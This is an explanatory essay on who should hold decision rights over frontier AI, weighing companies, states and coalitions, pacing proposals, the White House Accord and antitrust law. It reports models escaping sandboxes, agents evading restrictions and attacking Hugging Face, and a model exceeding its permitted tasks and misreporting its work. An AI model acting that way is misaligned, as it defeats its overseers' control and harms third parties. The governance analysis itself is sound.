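# Companies, countries or coalitions: who should hold decision rights in international agreements on advanced AI

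## Who decides about advanced AI now, and what could be assigned differently?

International agreements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) set common rules that governments, companies or both accept for building and using the most capable AI models. Only a few companies or public bodies, usually called frontier developers, train models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. Two of the best known are the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

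The existing agreements are mostly voluntary, and many countries have not joined them. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, repeats a 2024 United Nations estimate that the wealthy G7 countries were party to all seven of the most important initiatives, while a hundred countries were party to none. Many stronger arrangements have been proposed. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed forty-nine proposals for new bodies, with functions ranging from scientific assessment to enforcing restrictions. They listed as an open question whether such a body should decide by consensus or simple majority. Either rule requires first deciding whose votes count. The candidates are individual developers, the leading developers as a group, the countries with legal authority over them, and coalitions of countries.

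### Five decisions, and who took them

Five decisions matter most in this debate: whether to start a large training run, use a new model inside the company, release it to customers, pause, or share the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with suitable hardware run a copy. A decision right is the authority to permit, forbid, delay or set conditions on steps like these.

OpenAI took the first four of these decisions itself within about six weeks in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers test a model. On 20 September, an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) got around its internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then began a second pause, in which it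 stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and running them with tools, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

On 28 September, it became public that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model had gone beyond the tasks it had permission for and misreported what it had done. The company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*), and OpenAI had set that bar itself. On 1 October, eleven days after the second pause began, the company restarted both training and internal use of its frontier models, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI published a longer account, *Securing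 our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reviewing a company's systems is different from holding a decision right, because an evaluator can find a fault and still have no authority to stop a training run.

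In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, Chesterman writes, though it kept controls on advanced chips. As far as that rule was concerned, the choice of whether to export the weights went back to the developers.

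Public authorities have concentrated on the later stages, especially release. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), has been able to enforce the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that in extreme cases it could also withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) presents this remark as a new step in the Commission's public statements. The first formal use of the powers was milder: on 24 August, the Commission's AI Office sent model providers requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*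 (Mätzler) describes these requests as less simple than their title suggested.

A small staff and an exemption for testing limit these powers in practice. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes, and the dispute is over whether it applies when a model under test escapes. A Commission official said the law applies once an escaped model affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Some lawyers doubt this. The Commission also depends heavily on what developers tell it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in November that companies had reported incidents but that her officials had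 learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

US states have passed their own AI laws in the absence of a comprehensive federal law, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. A state can, for example, require an audit, in which an outside examiner checks a developer's safety practices. Whether states may keep adding such duties is disputed. A House bill of July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of its sponsors published a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

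An audit law puts a condition on release but leaves the decision with the company. How much the condition constrains the company depends on what follows a bad audit. Florida's attorney general has sought a stronger measure, a court order to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Chesterman notes that the Trump administration's scheme for federal scrutiny of frontier models before release is voluntary and that its benchmarking process is secret.

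### Three choices inside every proposal

A proposal to change this state of affairs has to settle three things, and people often discuss them as if they were one.

This section distinguishes the parties and duty-holders in an agreement, its unit of account, and the decision right. A party signs the agreement and answers to the other signatories for keeping it. A duty-holder must do, or refrain from doing, what the agreement says. The unit of account is the entity whose activity the agreement adds up and compares with a limit. It could be a single training run, a company, a country or a group of countries.

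Suppose thirty countries sign a treaty that caps the training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) that any one company may use in a year, and a council of seven of those countries votes on requests to exceed the cap. The countries are the parties to the treaty, and the companies are the duty-holders. The company is also the unit of account, because the cap applies to each company separately. The council holds the decision right over exceptions, and the other twenty-three countries have no seat on it. If the treaty counted compute by country instead, the signatories and the council would stay the same, but two developers in the same country would have to share one allowance, and somebody would have to divide it between them.

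"Countries should decide" is an incomplete proposal because it could mean that countries sign the agreement, that the agreement counts their activity, or that they vote. A person may want one of these without the others. An agreement could also divide the five decisions among different bodies. For example, it could let the developer decide whether to start a training run, let a national regulator decide whether to allow release, and let only an international council order an emergency pause.

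Existing instruments already split roles between governments and developers. In 2023 the G7 governments wrote and adopted the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Natorski (2025) points out in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the code also allows each jurisdiction to apply it in its own way. In domestic law, the FRONTIER Act uses the amount of computation in training as its unit of account. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of company size.

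### Two meanings of "bloc"

The word "bloc" is also ambiguous, because writers on AI use it for both groups of companies and groups of countries. A developer bloc is several frontier developers, from one or more countries, that accept common rules as a group. A state coalition is a group of some, but not all, countries that sets rules together and may put outsiders at a disadvantage.

The EU is the most developed state coalition in this field. Its AI Act bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Since 2 December 2026, when the ban began to apply, such systems may not enter the EU market, wherever their makers are based.

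A developer's membership in a bloc of companies does not make its government a member of a bloc of countries, or vice versa. If three American developers and one Chinese developer adopted the same testing rule, they would form a developer bloc even if neither government had joined any group. Companies form a bloc only when they accept common rules, so a shared opinion is not enough. Rai mentions that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for slower AI development in September 2026, but those calls alone did not make their companies a bloc.

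### How a treaty comes to bind a company

The parties to a treaty are normally states because a treaty is a promise under international law, and states are the main bodies with the standing to make one. International organisations sometimes can too. This legal arrangement has a practical basis, since a government can pass laws for everyone on its territory, send inspectors and collect fines. A company can promise only its own conduct, ordinarily through a contract or a public pledge.

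A treaty usually binds a company indirectly, through national law. Suppose that a treaty forbids training runs above a certain size without a safety review. The government of a country where a frontier developer works signs the treaty, and the country ratifies it by completing whatever approval its constitution requires. Its legislature then passes a law that obliges developers to apply to a national agency for the review. (In some countries, courts can apply a treaty directly, but a review scheme would still need an agency and a procedure.) The agency examines applications, refuses some and penalises developers that go ahead without approval. A developer that objects goes to its national courts. If the legislature never passes the law, a developer that skips the review has broken no rule that applies to it, and the other parties to the treaty have a complaint against its government.

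Any of these steps can fail. In early December 2026 the United States, home to both OpenAI and Anthropic, still had no comprehensive federal AI law, so an American promise about frontier training would probably need new legislation before it changed what either company had to do. International texts can also commit states without committing companies. Chesterman observes that in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states committed themselves to various actions by 2030, including making their legislation on digital technology comply with international law, but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights.

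Treaties are also slow. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a working paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, predicted that binding conventions would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. It instead predicted a patchwork of bodies open to all states, narrow coalitions of countries, and some bodies in which companies are formal members alongside governments.

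### Two accounts of present power

How much a new agreement would change depends on who holds power now, and two recent scholars describe that very differently.

In his October 2026 review of a long book by Maas, co-author of the survey of proposed institutions, Chesterman objects that Maas keeps asking what "we" should do about AI, which obscures who could do it. He finds the word more than 400 times. On Chesterman's account, a few private firms choose what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. But he thinks states also have power, because they can regulate markets, control inputs such as chips and impose costs on the firms. His best evidence for this is American chip controls, and he cites the abandoned controls on weights as evidence that such power can lapse with a change of government.

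Chesterman bases his essay on argument, legal texts and other scholars' work, and does not measure how often firms or governments get their way. OpenAI's conduct between August and October closely fits his description, but one company is limited evidence.

Natorski finds that states remain the main decision-makers in AI diplomacy, from agenda-setting through negotiation to implementation. Companies and civil society are mainly consulted. When the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, prepared its convention on AI, experts, campaigners and companies all contributed, but states negotiated the most sensitive part behind closed doors at the request of the United States. More than 2,000 delegates attended the first international summit on military AI, in The Hague, but the Dutch government was responsible for preparing and negotiating the joint text before the summit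 began. Natorski's evidence runs to mid-2025 and comes from public documents, meetings he attended and a few anonymous interviews.

That is good evidence about who writes declarations, but weaker evidence about who controls AI. Natorski studied forums whose rules reserve the final decision for governments, so he was likely to find governments in charge there. Most of the commitments are also non-binding, and deciding their wording does not give anyone authority over a training run. Natorski acknowledges that industry may influence governments indirectly and leaves that for further research.

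Both can be largely right, because Chesterman mainly describes development and Natorski diplomacy. They still disagree about powers that states hold but seldom use. Natorski places companies in the "shadow" of state authority, where they have room to act but all parties know that governments can step in. Chesterman doubts that those with power have much incentive to use it towards a common end. If a government could block a release but never does, it is still the final authority in Natorski's view, while in Chesterman's the company has in practice made the decision.

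The European Commission may soon supply some evidence. In early December 2026, Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

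## Why treat the leading developers as one group?

The European Commission is dealing with OpenAI and Anthropic separately. Several proposals from 2026 would instead have the leading developers accept, as a group, common rules on how fast they build and what they must check first.

The argument for treating the leading developers as one group rests on four claims. Only a few companies can train frontier models. Those companies know how their models behave and can stop a training run. Each of them rushes mainly because the others do. And a handful of chief executives can agree on something in days, while a treaty takes years. If all four are right, an agreement among these companies would cover most of the dangerous activity long before governments could conclude a treaty.

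### Testing the four steps

Observers disagree about how many companies lead the field. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that the rest will struggle to catch up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counts four big laboratories, adding Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Google's releases in autumn 2026 support the longer list. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and it claims first place for the last of them on an index of coding agents. The same article reports an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead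 of Chinese models.

Those gaps limit what a group can achieve alone. Suppose the leaders are nine months ahead and the followers keep up their speed. If the leaders stop, the followers catch up in nine months. If the leaders halve their speed, the followers catch up in eighteen months, but the leaders have still delayed their own progress by only nine. However the group spreads its slowdown, it can delay its progress only by the length of its lead before outsiders catch up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hoped to gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. By his own estimate of the lead, American companies could gain a year at most, unless the followers also slow down or depend on the leaders for their progress. Berkowitz quotes him as writing that the American lead over authoritarian governments limits how far democracies can slow down.

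The claim that developers have the knowledge and hold the switch is mostly true, with one large exception. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox during a cybersecurity test, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, calls this the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. So a developer may hold the switch but fail to use it in time. A developer's knowledge is also private. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

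Even where the claim holds, it shows that developers must be duty-holders, since nobody else can carry out an order to stop, but not that they should decide when to stop.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the rivalry between developers as a prisoner's dilemma. In a two-developer version, each can race or slow down. The outcomes for one of them, scored from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), are racing while the rival slows (4), slowing together (3), racing together (2) and slowing alone (1). Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, so a promise to slow down has little credibility without a penalty for breaking it. In what game theorists call an assurance game, the top two scores are swapped, so slowing together is best and racing alone comes second. Each developer will then slow down if it is confident that the other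 will, and reliable information about the other may be all it needs.

OpenAI's complaint about not knowing what its rivals do fits the assurance game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have every reason to make the same complaint. Conduct is better evidence, and it is mixed. OpenAI paused in September without a promise from any rival. Anthropic postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker reports that no incident forced the delay, and Amodei called it "very substantial" for so close a race. Both companies still kept releasing frontier models during the autumn, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report. Developers will evidently give up some weeks on their own, but none has yet given up enough time to lose its place, which is the case where the two games would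 lead to different behavior.

The remaining consideration is speed. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The comparison is fair for treaties, but they are among the slowest things governments produce. The AI Futures Project argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that the American government could already require its companies to pace frontier development, with little setup time. If that is right, the companies can act faster than governments can reach an international agreement, but no faster than a national order could take effect. However, a national order lacks political support, since President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, as Alberto recounts.

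### Earlier promises made together

Developers have made joint commitments before. In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. Among other things, the companies promised to have people inside and outside the company test their systems before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and help people recognise AI-generated content. The commitments did not specify an inspector or a penalty for breaking them.

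Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was only a little above half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The scores give no credit for undisclosed measures, so a company that guards its weights well but says little about how would score badly. The security figure therefore probably understates what the companies do, but it is still a fair measure of what an outsider could confirm, including a rival deciding whether to slow down.

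Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories came from several countries and included Zhipu AI from China, Mistral from France and Samsung from South Korea. No earlier arrangement had come so close to a developer bloc that crosses borders. The commitments were also stricter. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them.

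But every company wrote its own thresholds. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks published after Seoul against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The scores show that a company could publish a framework with little in it. They don't show whether companies kept their Seoul commitments, because the Seoul text never asked them to meet the standards of those industries.

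In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The other Seoul signatories had no means of objecting. The change is the best evidence for the claim that rivalry sets the pace, since it came from the developer that had most emphasized its willingness to stop. It also counts against relying on the speed of companies, because they can drop a promise as quickly as they adopt it.

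### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

The first large proposal of 2026 came in July, when employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Envisioning's *Frontier-Pacing Mechanism* (2026), an entry in an online glossary, gives 1,224 signatories, including Amodei. They called for an internationally coordinated way to deliberately slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

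An employee's signature does not bind the employer. The action the signatories hoped for would determine whom the mechanism covered, who would check and what would happen to a company that refused. The signatories also did not agree on how much slowing they wanted. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, Axios reports. Dean Ball, another signatory, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, according to a post quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

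Amodei's essay of 12 September set out some of the missing mechanisms. He thought the industry should slow down because AI had begun to speed up AI research (recursive self-improvement), and because the Hugging Face attack suggested to him that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

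In the first step, each frontier developer would give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, continuing access like that of employees. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how models are trained and how the finished models behave. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other frontier companies.

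The second step would bind frontier companies in democratic countries to common safety standards and to limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law may forbid rivals to agree on such limits, so Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver (Miller 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him as writing that regulating all American frontier companies is the most effective method, because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

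The third step belongs to governments, which would try to reach agreements with China. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article by Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express, describes four ascending levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles. Sinha objects that satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. He is right, and this is the best reason to want someone inside the building, so the first step matters more to the third than its modest wording suggests.

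The replies came within hours. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also take in embedded evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but left the details for later. They did not all endorse the same thing. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from public release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei's main worry was about what happens inside a company before release, which Musk's version would not address. None of those endorsing the proposal gave a rate, according to The New Indian Express.

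### Can an invited evaluator restrain its host?

Amodei supported his first step with a precedent from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have influence only because a government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he expects the evaluators to end up working for the company. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects an evaluator who has the same skills, works in the same office and earns a fifth as much to apply for a job there eventually. If the evaluators instead earn similar salaries, the money will have to come from Anthropic's investors. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal. He also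 cites another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

Karpf exaggerates when he writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, since the September essay had already asked governments to make evaluators compulsory. The Enron comparison also fits some evaluators better than others. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, as even The American Conservative acknowledges in an article hostile to Amodei. The same article reports that Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that is right, the answer to Karpf's question about who pays is, in Accenture's case, Anthropic.

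His central point stands. A company that dismisses its evaluators, or shows them less than it promised, currently faces only embarrassment. There are already signs of companies showing evaluators too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi judges that the laboratories are letting evaluators in but stopping short of employee-like access, because they have trade secrets to protect. Whether the lack of a stronger penalty ruins the scheme depends on which of the two games the developers are playing. In an assurance game, an evaluator who can only report is still useful, because each company is waiting for a credible report that a rival has slowed down. In a prisoner's dilemma, the report would only reveal which companies had cheated.

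### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Only their own promise binds the six companies, and the auditor would check whether they keep it. A company that doesn't sign loses nothing it already had.

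The New Indian Express reports that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI each telephoned Trump to stop a proposed self-regulatory body for the industry, arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories. That body might have acquired some authority over their companies. A few weeks later all three companies signed the accord, a promise that gave nobody such authority. Reluctant companies will join an arrangement that requires little of them, so their signatures are weak evidence that it will change what they do.

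Trump had said that he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents as similar to what the accord advocates. Google's run of four frontier models also falls in this period. The terms that the Associated Press described did not prevent it, since they cover controls, auditors and committees but do not limit the speed of development.

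### Limits that laboratories would agree among themselves

On 30 November, two chief executives published their next proposals within hours of each other. They gave the decision right to different bodies.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman want limits because an AI that people cannot understand may escape their control even if it shares their values.

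OpenAI suggests setting a limit in terms of perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is calculated by averaging the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each word that actually came next, reversing the sign and raising *e* to the result. A model that always gives the right word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity.

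Perplexity is attractive as a limit because it is a single number that every laboratory already computes. But it depends on the test text and on how a model cuts text into pieces, so two laboratories' figures may not be comparable. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested the idea a week earlier, concedes that comparison between laboratories is hard and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness is more serious for a limit, because a developer could hold its perplexity at the agreed level and still make its models more capable by other means. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, according to the same article, because they come from the company's internal code.

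The proposal would bind the laboratories that agree to it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. They also do not discuss a role for governments, though Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

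Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they propose an agreement among laboratories. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, takes the premise more literally. She would give the question to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments. An assembly would still need someone to make developers obey it. But her proposal shows that a developer bloc, however well it behaves, cannot give everyone else a reason to accept its choices as their own.

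### Amodei turns to legislation

Amodei had meanwhile moved away from agreement among companies. In Part 2 he proposes five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

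The law would bind every frontier developer within its reach. Each would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity and for loss of control. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block release, and also training and internal use, subject to a defined administrative process. These details come from Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary that is hostile but summarises the principles at some length. The head of one American developer is therefore asking for decision rights over these companies to be transferred to government, which no government now holds.

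The speed limit is a waiting period. After training a frontier model with significantly higher capabilities, a company could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. The wait would give people time to study the new model before using it to build the next one.

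Anthropic already applies a waiting period to itself, with an exemption for safety work. It lasts 14 days (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*), so the legal wait would be about four to six times as long. Anthropic may be starting small, but more likely 14 days is roughly as long as it thinks it can wait while its rivals don't have to. If so, the 14-day rule is an argument for the law.

A legal duty does not guarantee an honest effort. thezvi supports requiring risk assessments but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that Meta or xAI, or for that matter Anthropic, would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic has a compliance framework for SB 53, California's frontier AI law, but treats a separate document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, as the real one.

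### Who gains from the rules?

The most common objection to all these plans is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, a former Trump official, answered the September essay by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, it would prove that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". The companies have done better on that test than he expected, since OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's delay both came without a government order. Neither sacrifice is large, and Anthropic's came just after it had sold shares to the public, but Sacks did not say how much the companies had to slow down.

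Sacks also argues that liability already makes developers pay for models that misbehave. But, as The New Indian Express points out, the agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed third parties, so pressure from OpenAI's own customers would not have made the company pay for the damage. Lawsuits can do that, but only after the harm is done, and nobody can insure against a catastrophe. Amodei would keep liability alongside regulation, and companies that complied with the new law could still be sued.

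A second version of the objection is that heavy rules would stifle new companies because only established ones can afford to comply, as The American Conservative argues. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, makes the same complaint in Freedom Bunker, saying that rules designed for laboratories with large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and then shut out newcomers. The usual answer is to exempt companies below a certain size. Lawfare reports that some bills apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but that startups deny this frees them from the burden.

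The threshold answers the objection that the rules would crush a company of ten people. It is less help to a company with $499 million in revenue, which would face the full set of rules just as it became a serious competitor. Sinha adds that a system of certificates for each level of capability tends to freeze the ranking of companies from when it began. Any rule of this kind therefore seems to protect incumbents to some extent, and its supporters would do better to admit this and argue that the safety is worth it.

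The evidence is against the crude version of the charge that Anthropic is seeking that protection. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in March, and as Sinha remarks, "One does not usually capture a regulator that is punishing you." Amodei also wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. A company drafting rules to suit itself would normally ask for a single federal standard and a shield from lawsuits, and he opposes both. The suspicion is more plausible for the evaluators. Sacks says that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic, and if a future law let agencies license outside testers, much of the law's practical effect would depend on which testers they chose.

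Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI behave but says nothing about the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. That objection extends beyond the developers to any government with the power to block a training run. But solving the problem that defeated the earlier promises requires giving a government that power. A statute would cover Google, Meta and SpaceXAI whether or not their leaders posted their agreement. It would not cover developers in China, for whom Amodei falls back on export controls and talks between governments.

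## Can competing developers lawfully agree to slow down together?

Amodei wanted government support for coordination between companies because competition law may forbid it. Customers usually gain when rivals race to improve a product. If the rivals agree to slow down, none of them risks losing customers to a better model, and customers wait longer for improvements. Competition authorities are therefore suspicious of agreements to slow down, much as they are of agreements to raise prices.

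### Restraints of trade in American and European law

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or cut output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. For most others, courts apply the rule of reason and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a joint slowdown could count as a cut in output. If a court considered it a "naked" restraint, whose only purpose is to restrict production, it would probably reject any safety justification. Companies can be fined up to $100 million, executives can go to prison, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

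Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, because Congress had chosen competition and a defendant could not justify restraining it by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. The case for an AI slowdown relies on a similar safety argument. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision arguably bars authorities from weighing a gain in safety against a loss of competition.

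David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argues that agreements preventing a catastrophe increase output and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. An ancillary restraint is a restriction that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs. Suppose three developers build a test for a newly discovered flaw and agree not to release affected models until the test is ready. The delay supports their joint project and ends when the project does. Lawrence's argument is much weaker for a promise to improve models by no more than a fixed amount each year, because the promise has no purpose beyond the slowdown itself.

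Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit or control technical development. Companies can break this rule without a formal agreement. In cases about pricing software, a senior Commission official has said that concerted practices or an exchange of information are enough, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026).

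Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit, every restriction must be indispensable, and the companies must not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. The companies have to prove all four. In a decision published in 2000, the Commission exempted an agreement among washing-machine manufacturers to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient machines. Buyers would save on electricity, pollution would fall, and the manufacturers would still compete on price and design.

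Indispensability would be the hardest condition for AI developers to meet. They would have to show that they could not achieve the same safety by slowing down separately. They have a good argument if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, since each would lose by slowing down alone. But OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's postponed training run, the best evidence of their good faith, are also evidence that they don't need an exemption, because each company acted without an agreement.

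### Which kinds of cooperation are risky?

Sharing safety findings carries the least antitrust risk. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust authorities, said companies could normally share technical information about cyber threats if they left out prices, output and business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats reports of AI incidents, model vulnerabilities and malicious uses as similar to that information. A report about a flaw could still raise antitrust concerns if it revealed when a company planned to release its next model.

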